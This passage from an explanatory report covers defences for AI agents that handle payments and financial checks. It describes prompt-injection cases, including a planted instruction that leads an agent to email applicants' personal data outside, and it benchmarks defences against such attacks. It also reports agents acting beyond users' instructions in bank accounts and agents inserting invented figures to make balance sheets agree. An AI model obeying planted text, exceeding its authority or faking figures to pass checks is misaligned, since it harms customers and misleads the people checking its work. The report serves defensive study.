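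If a successful attack costs the firm €2,000, stopping 14 more in every 100 attempts saves an average of €280 per attempt. The stricter method pays for itself only if the firm faces more than about 37 attempts a month. If a successful attack costs €10,000, the payment cap, the threshold falls to between seven and eight attempts a month. The calculation favours the stricter method because it assumes that the clerk makes no mistakes and ignores the cost of late payment.

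### CaMeL: planning before reading

A detector tries to recognise malicious text. Other designs let the text be malicious but keep it from deciding what the agent does.

CaMeL, a design from 2025, divides the work between two models, as Peters-Gill and colleagues describe. For the invented firm, it could work like this:

1. A clerk asks the agent to pay the invoices for delivered orders.
2. A planning model sees this request and descriptions of the tools, but no invoice. It writes a short program that reads each invoice, finds the order and the receipt, computes the amount and pays the supplier.
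3. A second model reads the invoice and returns the order number. It has no tools, so it cannot make a payment.
4. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call. The firm could require the supplier's account number to come from its own records.

If an invoice tells the agent to pay a second bill, the agent does not do so, because the program has no such step.

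Planted text can still affect the values that the second model returns, for example by making it report €9,000 instead of €2,000. It can also influence which of the program's existing paths the agent takes. If the program pays urgent invoices immediately, a false claim of urgency could trigger that path. To keep planted text from setting the amount, the firm can have code compute it from the purchase order and the warehouse receipt, so that the invoice contributes only an order number. A dishonest supplier could then name another of its own open orders, but could not choose the price or the account.

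The separation can also fail when agents pass work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The first two agents handled the text as data, but the second put it into a message to the third, which treated the whole message as an instruction from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

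The same could happen if one of the firm's agents read invoices and another made payments. The researchers propose sending instructions and data separately, and having software reject any instruction that contains text from a tool's output. Averaged across five models, attacks succeeded 0.0% of the time with this defence, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL on its own, and 12.9% with no defence.

### FIDES: labels on data

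*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that does not require a full plan in advance. Software labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted. When a tool returns untrusted text, the software stores it and shows the planning model only a name for it, such as "invoice text 1". The model can pass this name to another tool without reading the text.

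If the planning model opens the text, the system treats everything it decides afterwards as untrusted, and a policy engine blocks consequential actions such as payments. The planning model can instead ask a second model, which has no tools, to read the text and answer a question, such as whether the invoice mentions a partial delivery. The firm could restrict the answer to yes or no. Planted text can still make the answer wrong, but it cannot pass a new instruction to the planning model through a single yes or no.

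The policy can also set different rules for different parts of a request. In one of the researchers' examples, the recipient of a message must come from a trusted source, but the message itself may include text from the web. A payments department could likewise require the payee to come from a trusted source but allow text from other sources in the payment reference.

### The cost in completed work

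AgentDojo has 16 banking tasks, such as scheduling a payment or updating a customer's details. Pairing each with nine attackers' goals gives 144 attacks. With GPT-4o, FIDES and CaMeL blocked all of them but completed only about half of the harmless tasks:

| Agent | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 48 | 98.8% |
| Basic agent with policy checks | 0 | 37.5% |
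| FIDES without policy checks | 7 | 65.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 52.5% |
| CaMeL | 0 | 50.0% |

The CaMeL figures come from a separate study (Zhang and Lu, 2026, in *ATrust*), so they are not strictly comparable with the others. Hempel and colleagues also found, in a test with GPT-4.1, that no banking attack succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 36.1% of the tasks while under attack. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance across AgentDojo as "comparable", which is too generous for the banking tasks.

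Many of the tasks FIDES failed were ones it was supposed to block. They required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and the policy forbids payments made on that basis. The same policy would block an agent that pays according to the instructions on an invoice. The invented firm can avoid much of this problem by taking only the order number from the invoice, as described above, but a clerk would still have to handle invoices without an order.

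CaMeL also reduces task completion less for stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on a set of industrial maintenance tasks, where it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average drop was 13.4 points. At that rate, about 1,340 more of the firm's 10,000 invoices would need a clerk, which would still be a lot for a payments department.

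The zeros in the table depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so their labels covered every place where an attack could appear. A firm does not know in advance where attackers will plant text, so labeling data by its source is safer. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) does this in the same banking tasks, marking the contents of every file as untrusted. A firm can still mislabel a source, for example by trusting a supplier list when suppliers can edit their own entries through a website.

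### Letting some outside text through

Strict separation fails when an agent needs outside instructions to finish its work. Zhang and Lu report that CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn, a benchmark with 60 shopping, daily-life and programming tasks in which websites and messages often contain instructions the agent should follow.

ATrust initially trusts only the user's request. A small model then divides each new document into pieces and admits those relevant to the task. With GPT-4o on AgentDyn, ATrust cut attack success from 37.8% to 4.4%, and the agent completed more tasks than without a defence. However, relevant text can still be false, as when an invoice lists a fraudulent account number.

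Kairos, which Hempel and colleagues built mainly for agents that write software, delays decisions about doubtful actions. It immediately allows actions that a written policy clearly permits and refuses those the policy clearly forbids. It holds the rest while the agent continues working, and a language model or a person decides on each one just before it would become irreversible. By then, the agent's later steps may have revealed an attack.

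On AgentDojo as a whole, Kairos cut attack success from 47.0% to 2.7% and completed 85.1% of harmless tasks, about the same as an agent without it. A strict version that refused every doubtful action stopped about as many attacks but completed only 42.7% of harmless tasks. The model that makes the final decision also reads the untrusted text, so an attacker can try to mislead it too. Hempel and colleagues limit the damage by letting this model decide only on actions the policy leaves open.

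This approach suits supplier invoices, which often arrive weeks before they are due. The firm could hold a doubtful payment until the due date without owing late interest. If the agent meanwhile read another document from the same supplier and then tried to pay an account not on file, the firm could cancel both payments before either reached the bank. Card payments and share orders leave too little time for this.

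## Proving that a payment matches what the customer authorised

The invented firm runs both its agent and its payment software, so it can compare each payment with its own orders and receipts. A bank whose customer uses an outside agent cannot do this, because it receives a login and a request to move money but no record of what the customer asked the agent to do.

### Agents in customers' bank accounts

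This problem became public in October 2026, when Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that major US banks had detected outside agents operating in customers' accounts. The customers had generally given the agents their usernames and passwords. Her unnamed sources also said that some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions.

Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* says Reuters confirmed part of this the same day. International Business Times UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* notes that the claim that agents exceeded their instructions came only from Axios.

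| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Banks are blocking or restricting outside agents | Public statements by several banks, and two unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters |
| Customers have shared their logins with agents | Unnamed sources who spoke to Axios and Reuters |
| Some agents went beyond their instructions | Unnamed sources who spoke to Axios |
| Customers lost money as a result | No confirmed reports |

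The example of unapproved behaviour in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* is an agent that phoned a bank to complain without consulting the account holder. This is much less serious than an unwanted transfer. Mills told CBS News that the agents were largely following their users' instructions and had not hacked or emptied any accounts. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not seen rogue agents on its platforms.

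The banks may not know how often agents exceed their instructions. According to Mills's sources, many cannot tell whether a customer directed an agent's activity. If an agent moves €500 to a savings account, the bank sees the transfer but not the conversation that led to it.

### Blocking, read-only access and new terms

Banks responded by restricting what agents can do and changing who bears the loss. The table combines details from National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026), The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026), TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* and EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts*.

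| Bank | Access for outside agents | Position on losses |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Read-only, through approved data-sharing services | From January 2027, a customer who lets an agent in authorises everything it does |
| Citi | Read-only, through approved data-sharing services | The customer is responsible, even if someone hacks the agent |
| Bank of America | Limited until the bank has worked out who is liable | The customer may be responsible |
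| Wells Fargo | Allowed, but the bank can block it | From 24 November 2026, the agent's requests count as the customer's |

Charles Schwab, a broker, also blocks agents that try to move clients' money, which its chief executive said happens 10 to 20 times a week. It is developing a connection that would let agents read balances but not make transactions.

Wells Fargo tells customers in *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), its summary of the changes, that it "may" treat an agent's requests as their own. The agreement itself goes further, according to *Bankerna*, an article on the Swedish news site Realtid, and makes customers responsible even when an agent exceeds the authority they gave it. Customers must also withdraw that authority in time, keep proof that they did and show it if the bank asks. The bank's reason is that customers can grant and withdraw an agent's authority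 outside the bank's systems, where it may not see the change. Elaine Duffus, a consultant quoted in the article, asks what happens if a customer can prove that they told the agent to stop but it carried on.

The new terms may not settle who pays. EURweb notes that existing consumer protections for unauthorised electronic transfers may still apply, and The Paypers reports that officials think the law may need clarifying.

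The banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out, because an agent could move a customer's idle cash to an account that pays more interest. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and The Paypers cites an estimate that paying 3% on this money would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. This could make the banks slower to offer agents a safe way to move money, even if their security concerns are valid.

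### Giving the agent its own access

A customer's agent needs its own login for the same reason the invoice agent does. If the agent uses the customer's password, the bank cannot tell the agent from the customer or limit them separately, as the National Law Review points out.

The alternative is delegated access, in which the bank gives the agent its own identity and a token, a digital credential that the agent presents with each request. The bank can restrict what the token allows. For example, a customer could authorise an agent to pay only the electricity company, up to €100 a month, until the end of the year.

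| | Customer's password | Agent's own token |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the request | Customer and agent look the same | The log names the agent |
| Permitted actions | Everything the customer can do | Paying the electricity company |
| Most the agent can spend | The customer's usual limits | €100 a month |
| How access ends | The customer changes the password | The token expires, or the customer cancels it |

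Banks already do something similar for people. The May 2026 version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) let a customer appoint delegates, each with a separate username and password. The customer could allow some delegates only to view the account and others to make transactions as well. If the customer gave notice withdrawing a delegate's authority, it ended once the bank had had a reasonable opportunity to act on the notice.

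But the same agreement held customers responsible for their delegates' transactions, "including those you did not want or intend", unless the law prohibited this. Giving an agent separate access makes its actions easier to trace and limit, but does not by itself make the bank bear the loss.

Some firms already offer parts of this design. Chase customers who share account data with the financial app Empower can choose whether their consent lasts six months, one year or indefinitely, according to Empower's *Chase Consent Duration Changes*. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* describes how the investment app Robinhood lets agents trade. Robinhood's accounts for agents hold separate funds, set limits and include a switch that stops the agent, but the customer still bears the risk.

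A token limits the damage an agent can do, but it doesn't show that a payment matches what the customer wanted. If a customer lets an agent spend €100 at an office-supplies shop and it spends €87, the token alone cannot show whether the agent bought the right printer cartridge.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to link each payment to a signed record of what the customer authorised. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) describes version 0.2, which was released in April 2026.

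AP2 uses digital signatures and hashes. The signer creates a signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed and whether the content has changed since. A hash is a short code that software computes from a document, and it changes if the document changes.

A purchase involves five roles:

| Role | What it does |
|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds products, fills the cart and drafts the mandates |
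| Trusted surface | Shows the mandates to the customer and records their approval |
| Merchant | Signs the final cart and completes the sale |
| Credential provider | Checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token for that purchase |
| Merchant's payment processor | Checks the token against the purchase and settles the payment |

A mandate in AP2 is a signed record of an authorisation. The checkout mandate shows the merchant that the customer authorised the purchase. The payment mandate shows the credential provider, the processor and any card network involved that the customer authorised the payment. Each mandate has an open form, which sets limits before there is a cart, and a closed form, which covers one specific purchase.

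| | Open form | Closed form |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout mandate | What the agent may buy | The exact cart |
| Payment mandate | How much it may spend | The exact amount |

A customer who is present approves the closed mandates directly after seeing the final cart and price. If the customer will be absent, they approve open mandates in advance, and the agent later signs the closed ones with its own key.

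### One purchase under a €100 limit

Suppose the invented firm's office manager needs a printer cartridge that is out of stock. She wants the agent to buy one when it becomes available, for no more than €100 including delivery. Since she will be absent at the time of purchase, it works like this:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate for one cartridge of a named model and an open payment mandate for up to €100.
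2. The trusted surface shows her both mandates, and she approves them. They are signed with her own credential or with a key held by a trusted company that provides the agent. Both contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
3. She leaves the session.
4. The cartridge comes back into stock. The agent puts it in a cart, and the merchant signs a checkout for €87, made up of €79 for the cartridge and €8 for delivery.
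5. The agent creates and signs the two closed mandates. Both contain the hash of the merchant's signed checkout, and each is linked to its open mandate.
6. The credential provider checks the open and closed payment mandates, including the €100 limit, and issues a payment token.
7. The merchant checks the open and closed checkout mandates against the cart it signed and starts the payment.
8. The processor checks the token and settles the payment. The agent receives a receipt for the checkout and another for the payment.

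Each record proves something different:

| Record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed open mandates | The manager approved these limits for this agent | Whether the limits express what she wanted |
| Merchant's signed checkout | The merchant offered this cart for €87 | Whether €87 is a good price |
| Closed mandates signed by the agent | The agent's key approved this cart and amount | Whether the agent chose well |
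| Payment receipt | The payment went through | Whether the cartridge arrived |

If the agent fills a cart worth €120, the credential provider should refuse the payment because it exceeds the limit in the open mandate. The payment should also fail if the merchant raises the price from €87 to €95 after step 5. The new price is still below the limit, but the new checkout has a different hash, so the agent would have to sign new closed mandates.

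The proof of the manager's approval depends on the trusted surface. If it showed her a limit of €100 but recorded €1,000, the signature would be valid for the wrong amount. Aviv and colleagues therefore require the surface to display the mandates faithfully and assume that no language model runs it.

### Valid signatures on a bad purchase

The signatures protect the mandates from changes after signing, but not the product descriptions, search results and messages that the agent used to choose the purchase. If the merchant's catalogue wrongly lists another cartridge as the named model, the agent can buy the wrong one with valid signatures. An instruction planted in a product page could have the same effect.

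Aviv and colleagues identified 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight of them high-risk in at least one of five ways to deploy it. They then demonstrated attacks covering all eight. They found no complete public deployment, so they built their own test system. Their results therefore show that the attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed against real shops.

A customer who is present may notice the wrong cartridge before approving it, but an absent customer has to rely on the open mandate. If the manager approves "office supplies up to €100", almost any cart below that amount passes. Naming the cartridge model rules out most wrong products. Lowering the limit to €90 reduces how much she can overpay, but a limit of €85 would have prevented the agent from buying this cartridge at all.

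A genuine mandate can also be reused or applied to the wrong purchase. According to Aviv and colleagues, an earlier study found such weaknesses in version 0.1. Version 0.2 added defences against reuse. A closed mandate should authorise only one purchase. An open mandate may authorise several, but only if its terms permit this and the total stays within the budget.

Suppose the manager's open mandate allows repeat purchases up to a total of €100, and the first purchase costs €87. A second purchase for €87 is below €100 on its own but would bring the total to €174. Software that checks each purchase separately would approve it, so the verifier needs a record of earlier purchases, as the policy engine does for split invoices.

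### When every step is valid but the result is wrong

Suppose the first purchase goes through but the agent never receives the receipt. It starts again with a new cart, and the merchant signs a second checkout. Each purchase can have valid signatures and its own closed mandates, but the firm has bought two cartridges instead of one.

*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines the AP2, x402, MPP and ACP protocols for inconsistencies of this kind. The analysis uses Tamarin, a program that tries to prove that a protocol has a given property however many sessions run at once. The model includes an attacker who can intercept, change and resend messages, and an agent that may, for any reason, pick the wrong service or repeat a request.

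Many of the properties they tested have this form:

for every Effect(γ) at time i, there is a Requirement(γ) at an earlier time j < i.

γ stands for the details that must match, such as the customer, merchant, cart and amount. In the cartridge example, the effect is a payment of €87 and the requirement is an authorisation for the same cart and amount. If γ left out the cart, an authorisation for one product could justify payment for another.

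This formula alone does not prevent double payment. If the manager authorises one payment at 10:00 and the software makes it twice, at 10:05 and 10:06, both payments have an earlier authorisation. The researchers therefore tested separately whether an authorisation could be used only once.

They specified each property before running Tamarin and built a model of the protocol from its published documents and code. They also confirmed that an ordinary payment could go through in the model, because a protocol in which nobody can pay would trivially satisfy many security properties. When Tamarin found a sequence of steps that broke a property, they checked whether the protocol's documents allowed it. They then added the smallest missing rule and ran Tamarin again.

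Of the study's 86 cases across the four protocols, 46 reproduced known problems or calibrated the method, and 40 were new findings. Not all 40 are flaws in AP2, and each shows only that a model of a protocol allows an inconsistent result, which a shop's own software may already prevent. The researchers confirmed ten representative findings outside the models, using working code, the protocols' software kits or step-by-step reconstructions.

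The analysis assumes that the cryptography is secure and that honest participants protect their keys. It does not cover the quality of the agent's choices, so it would not detect an agent that paid €87 for a cartridge available elsewhere for €60.

### Checks before the money moves

Some of these problems can be caught while the payment is in progress. Aviv and colleagues set out security requirements that a merchant, credential provider or processor can turn into checks:

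| Check | Example it would stop |
|---|---|
| Both closed mandates contain the hash of the same signed checkout | A payment approved for the cartridge goes towards another cart |
| The agent's key matches the one in the open mandates | Another agent uses the manager's approval |
| The cart and amount satisfy the open mandates | The agent spends €120 |
| The closed mandate is current and unused | The merchant charges the same mandate twice |
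| All purchases together stay within the budget | The agent makes a second €87 purchase from a €100 budget |

Each party should run its own checks rather than accept another's assurance. If the merchant and the processor each assume that the other has checked the cart, nobody checks it.

The budget check would stop the accidental second cartridge only because €174 exceeds €100. With a budget of €200 and permission for repeat purchases, the second order would pass every check in the table. The firm can prevent this by giving the manager's request a unique number and having the harness block a second checkout under that number until it has confirmed the outcome of the first. Payment systems use the same method to make retries safe, and MPP and ACP include mechanisms for it.

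Aviv and colleagues also built a scanner that examines how a firm has deployed AP2 and runs the relevant tests. They evaluated it only on their own test system, so a clean result does not prove that a firm's deployment is safe.

### What the records show in a dispute

AP2's records could make a dispute easier to resolve than one over a shared password. If the agent paid €120, the open mandate would show that the credential provider approved a payment above the limit. If someone used one closed mandate twice, the receipts could show two charges for the same authorisation. In both cases, the manager would have evidence that the payment broke the terms she approved.

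A dispute over the wrong cartridge is harder to settle. If the customer approved "office supplies up to €100", the records support the merchant, because the purchase met her conditions. If she named the model and the merchant's signed checkout lists a different one, the records support her. If the checkout lists the right model but the box contains another, she needs evidence from the delivery.

Who pays still depends on contracts and the law, not on these records. But the details the customer includes in the mandate affect what she can prove later, so she should name the product as well as the price.

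## Checking the intermediate steps

A payment can be within every limit and have every approval but still be for the wrong amount. To catch the error before the money leaves, the invented firm needs checkers. A checker is code, a solver or a second model that tests one step of the agent's work.

### Six checks in order of strength

| Check | Example of an error it catches | Example of an error it misses |
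|---|---|---|
| 1. Recomputation in code | €2,000 for 38 boxes at €50 | A correct sum based on the wrong receipt |
| 2. Accounting identities and reconciliation | A payment in the ledger that the bank statement lacks | Two errors that cancel out |
| 3. Comparison with the source record | A receipt from another order | A delivery that the warehouse recorded wrongly |
| 4. Solver on formalised rules | A claim of compliance when the figures break the rule | A rule or term that someone translated wrongly |
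| 5. Second model | A delivery note with an odd remark that no rule covers | A misreading that both models share |
| 6. The agent's own review | An empty field | A misreading that the agent repeats |

The order reflects how far the firm can trust a check's verdict, not how many errors the check finds. Recomputing a sum gives an almost certain result, but few wrong answers contain a wrong sum. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FinVerify*, sorted 190 failed runs of financial research agents by the earliest cause of the error:

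| Cause | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| Missing, wrong or unsupported source | 145 (76%) |
| Wrong definition, method or interpretation | 32 (17%) |
| Figures that are not comparable, such as different units | 8 (4%) |
| Wrong or outdated period | 3 (2%) |
| Arithmetic or sign error | 2 (1%) |

In one run, the agent opened the wrong income table and reported that Walmart's income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9%, when it had risen by 65.6%. Repeating the calculation would not have revealed the error. The shares are approximate because a language model did the sorting and no person checked it.

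### Recomputation and reconciliation

Arithmetic errors become rare when code does the calculation instead of the model. In *VerifiQuant*, Ko, Yeh and Lin (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model, 250 finance questions with one numerical answer each. It answered 77.6% correctly by itself, 91.2% when it wrote a program to calculate the answer, and 96.8% when it also received matching formulas.

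The last setup did much worse on 80 questions that the researchers altered so that no single number was a valid answer, for example by removing a required figure. It still returned a number for 48.8% of them. In one question, they changed a stock's earlier price to $2.50, and the program calculated a weekly gain of 6,500%. Running the program again would give the same result, but a rule that stops any price change above 200% caught the problem.

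Recomputation is therefore only as reliable as its inputs, which is another reason for the firm's code to read the warehouse receipt and the purchase order directly.

An accounting identity is an equation that must hold whatever the business did. For example, what the firm owes a supplier at the end of the month must equal what it owed at the start, plus new invoices, minus payments:

€12,000 + €8,000 − €9,000 = €11,000.

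Reconciliation compares two separate records of the same events, such as the ledger and the bank statement, usually after the agent has acted. If the ledger shows €13,000 and the bank statement differs by €2,000, the ledger may be missing a payment of that amount.

If the agent pays the right supplier €2,000 but books the payment under another supplier's name, total payments still match the bank statement, and the equation still holds for each supplier in the ledger. The firm can find the mistake by comparing its balances with the suppliers' statements. It should also keep the agent from editing the entries that a check relies on, since the agents that Krumdick and colleagues tested made balance sheets agree by inserting invented figures.

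These checks work well when the components of a figure are on file. US companies file their accounts with machine-readable labels that show which items add up to which subtotals. Guan and colleagues used these labels to test 600 answers about subtotals. Their software rejected 94 of 96 wrong numbers and accepted one, though it also rejected 17 of about 500 correct ones.

### Comparison with the source record

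An agent can copy a number correctly from the wrong place. To catch this, a checker has to compare the company, period, unit and type of figure as well as the number.

FinVerify first has a language model list each figure the agent used, with a word-for-word quote from the source and details such as the period and unit. Code discards any quote that does not appear in the source or does not contain the number, then compares the details and recomputes the result. The software accepts an answer only if every applicable check passes and rejects it if a check proves an error. If evidence is missing, it abstains, because missing evidence does not prove that the answer is wrong.

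Guan and colleagues compared FinVerify with a language-model judge on 357 agent answers, including the 190 wrong ones:

| | Model as judge | FinVerify |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 120 of 190 | 21 of 190 |
| Correct answers rejected | 12 of 167 | 65 of 167 |
| Accepted answers that were correct | 56.4% | 76.7% |

FinVerify also abstained on 67 answers. A person would therefore have to review 267 of the 357, and nearly a quarter of the accepted answers were still wrong. A firm could use such a system to sort research reports for review, but not to release payments.

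The comparison also favours FinVerify because it could read tables from company filings that the judge did not see. The researchers derived its error categories from the same 190 wrong answers they tested it on. Both systems used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small 2025 model, so a stronger judge might do better.

Invoices are easier to check than research reports, because code can compare the order number on the invoice with the one on the receipt.

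### Checking a loan covenant with a solver

Loan agreements often include covenants, which are conditions the borrower must meet while the loan is outstanding. Suppose a covenant limits debt to 3.5 times yearly earnings, and the borrower has debt of €36 million and yearly earnings of €10 million.

An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. For this borrower it receives three, in millions of euros:

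- debt = 36
- earnings = 10
- debt ≤ 3.5 × earnings

Since 3.5 × 10 = 35, the three conditions cannot all hold, so the borrower has broken the covenant. To comply, it would have to reduce its debt by €1 million or raise its earnings to 36 / 3.5 ≈ €10.29 million, an increase of 2.9%.

A spreadsheet could do this too, but a solver becomes more useful when the limit changes on set dates or after an acquisition, or when a figure is missing. If the lender does not know the borrower's earnings, the solver can show that the borrower could be either complying or in breach. It can also prove that two versions of a rule give the same result for every possible set of figures, which a spreadsheet cannot do.

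The proof shows that the borrower is within its debt limit only if the agent uses the loan agreement's definition of earnings. Suppose the borrower spent €1 million on closing a factory. The loan agreement deducts this cost from earnings, but the company's presentation to investors gives "adjusted earnings" of €11 million, which do not deduct it. If the agent uses this figure, the limit becomes 3.5 × 11 = €38.5 million. The solver correctly proves that 36 is below 38.5, and the agent reports that the borrower could take on another €2.5 million of debt. Under the agreement's definition, earnings are €10 million and the limit is €35 million, so the borrower is already €1 million over it.

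The firm can catch this by tying the solver's inputs to a separate record. If the agent reports a debt-to-earnings ratio of 3.27 (36 / 11) but the record gives earnings of 10, these conditions conflict:

debt = 36, earnings = 10, ratio = debt / earnings, |ratio − 3.27| ≤ 0.01.

FinVerify uses a solver in this way. This check works only if the record follows the loan agreement's definition of earnings. A safer formula would add up earnings from their parts, for example profit of 4, interest of 2, tax of 1 and depreciation of 3. Adding back the factory costs would require a fifth term, which a lawyer could compare with the agreement.

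### FormaFin: translating covenants into formulas

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *FormaFin*, trained small language models to translate a covenant into a solver formula once. The lender can then apply the same formula to new figures every quarter. Small models can run on the lender's own computers, which helps keep borrowers' data confidential. The method has three stages:

1. A larger model translates 1,000 covenants. The small model learns from the 789 translations that pass automatic checks.
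2. The small model writes more formulas, and a solver tests each one around the covenant's stated limit. If debt may be at most 3.0 times earnings, the formula must allow ratios of 2.94 and 3.00 and reject 3.06. The more tests a formula passes, the higher the model's reward.
3. Two separately trained models translate each new covenant. If the solver proves that their formulas always give the same result, the lender uses the formula. Otherwise an analyst reviews the covenant.

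The test set has 2,527 questions about 143 covenants from US loan agreements, covering whether the borrower complies, how far its earnings could fall before a breach and how much more it could borrow. A model with 7 billion parameters answered 64.8% correctly when it read each covenant and answered directly, and 94.8% when it wrote a formula for the solver. The best open model (one that a lender can download and run itself) was about four times larger and scored 88.8% when it answered directly. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a proprietary model, answered 97.0% correctly without a formula, but it had also helped produce the reference answers.

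Direct answers were least reliable when borrowers were just over the limit, which is when lenders most need them. A model with 70 billion parameters answered 94.6% of questions correctly when earnings could fall by 20% before a breach, but 52.2% when the borrower was 1% to 5% over the limit. It usually recognised the breach but miscalculated its size.

Hall and Eiers also used the formulas to check answers from seven other models. The formulas caught 95.6% to 99.7% of the errors and wrongly flagged 4.3% to 5.7% of correct answers. On covenants where two of the trained models provably agreed, the rate of wrong flags fell to at most 0.8%.

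A formula can pass every test and still be wrong. Of 397 formulas that gave the correct result on every test case, 50 (12.6%) differed from the reference formula on some other set of inputs. Of these, 47 applied the covenant before the date it took effect, which no test case covered. Similarly, a formula that worked on all of last year's invoices could fail on the first invoice under a new contract.

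Two models can also agree on a wrong formula. Two versions of the same model agreed on 132 covenants, but 19 of those formulas differed from the reference, mostly on dates around the start of the covenant. Models from different families agreed on fewer covenants (78% to 79%), but when they agreed, they answered at least 99.9% of questions correctly. A lender can therefore reduce errors by using models from different families and sending more covenants to an analyst.

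The high detection rates do not cover the factory-cost mistake. The researchers made up the borrowers' figures and gave each defined term, such as earnings, as a single amount, so no model had to work out what counts as earnings. Two other models, rather than an expert, wrote the reference formulas by translating each covenant. The researchers kept only the covenants on which the two agreed exactly, which favours simple ones. Accuracy was lower, at 88.8%, on the 27 covenants with date schedules or special conditions.

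### Financial law in Taiwan

*Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (Hsia, Yu and Jiang, January 2026) applied a similar method to 87 penalty cases from Taiwan's financial regulator. A language model translated the relevant laws and the facts of each case into conditions for a solver.

In one case, an insurer's capital ratio was 111%, and the law required corrective measures for ratios below 200%. The insurer had submitted an improvement plan but had not carried it out. The solver found that, given these facts, the insurer could not avoid a penalty. It then searched for the smallest change that would make the case lawful, which was to carry out the plan.

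A manual review found that the model's first translation was correct in 75 of the 87 cases (86.2%). Typical mistakes included leaving out affected clients and writing conditions that contradicted each other.

The researchers then deliberately made 24 cases impossible to fix and asked for changes that would remove the penalty. The language model alone was right in 33.3% of cases, and the solver in 100%. The solver's score is not evidence of accuracy, because its own results were the answer key. The language model's result is more informative, because the model declared 50 of the 63 fixable cases impossible to fix.

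Every case in the study had ended in a penalty, and the system rewrote its conditions until the solver found a violation. A compliance officer does not know the outcome of a new case in advance. The study did not test how often the method would find a violation when a firm had followed the law.

### VERAFI: formal rules in the prompt

*VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2026) also turns financial rules into formal conditions, but puts them in the agent's prompt. One rule defines return on assets as net income divided by average total assets. Software could test an answer against this rule, but VERAFI instead prompts the agent to check its own calculations against the rules and briefly mention any discrepancies. The rules are therefore soft instructions, and an agent that ignores one can still give its answer.

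The researchers tested several versions on questions about four companies' filings:

| System | Factually correct answers |
|---|---|
| Model with retrieved documents | 52.4% |
| + agent with calculator, code and web search | 90.4% |
| + formal rules in the prompt | 94.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the agent and its tools. The rules added 4.3 percentage points, but the paper does not state how many questions there were, so that gain could be due to chance. The agent was built on one Claude model, and another Claude model graded its answers. The study did not test software that enforced the same rules.

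Ko and colleagues make a closer comparison, using their 80 questions that have no valid answer. When the model received all the checks as text in one prompt, it still gave a number for 27.5% of them. VerifiQuant, which applies the checks in stages and stops at the first failure, gave one for 10.4%.

Much of this difference came from separating the decisions rather than from running the checks as code. In another version, the model received each check as text at the relevant stage and gave a number for only 8.8% of the questions. However, this version answered fewer ordinary questions (74.8%, compared with 84.0% for VerifiQuant), mainly because the programs the model wrote often failed to run. A firm that must keep some rules as text should therefore ask the model about them one at a time.

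Because of its checks, VerifiQuant left 16% of the ordinary questions unanswered, compared with under 1% for the system that had formulas but no checks. It also depends on a library of approved formulas. On 199 questions whose formula was missing from the library, it left 88.9% unanswered, while the system without checks answered 95.0% correctly. VerifiQuant is therefore better suited to invoices, which need the same few calculations every day, than to open-ended research.

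### Models as judges of financial work

Code cannot determine whether "two boxes to follow" on a delivery note explains a shortage, but a second model can at least assess whether it does. FinHarness used such models to look for attacks, but here we consider how well they find ordinary mistakes.

Several studies found that model judges agree with financial experts about as often as experts agree with one another. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), a panel of three models and three experienced analysts assessed 4,052 individual points about research reports. The models agreed with the analysts 84.8% of the time on average, and the analysts agreed with one another 81.1%. *ICBCBench* (2026) found that judges and experts agreed on which of two reports was better 72.9% of the time, also more often than experts agreed with one another, but it used only 15 samples. *FinTrace* (2026) found substantial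 agreement between judges and experts on how well agents had used financial tools.

These results don't contradict Guan and colleagues' test, in which the judge accepted 120 of 190 wrong answers. The studies measured agreement with experts, mostly on quality, which can be a matter of opinion, as when deciding whether a report is clear. Guan and colleagues compared each verdict with a known result, as one could with the sum due on an invoice.

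Judges work better with specific criteria. Krumdick and colleagues found that a written scoring guide raised the correlation between their judge's scores and those of human experts from 0.20 to 0.63. Small numerical mistakes are still hard for judges to catch. Hall and Eiers's model reached 94.8% accuracy when trained on solver tests, but 91.4% when trained on a judge's verdicts. The remaining errors were small, such as a wrong threshold, and showed up only when the formula was run at the limit.

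A judge's error rate can also change when the firm upgrades the agent. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) used the same judges to assess different coding agents, and the judges accepted more failed work from the more capable agents. Payments may differ from code, but the firm should still measure its judge's error rate again after each upgrade, using the new agent's work. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) recommends calibrating judges against cases rated by people and combining them with fixed checks in code.

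### Errors that the agent and checker share

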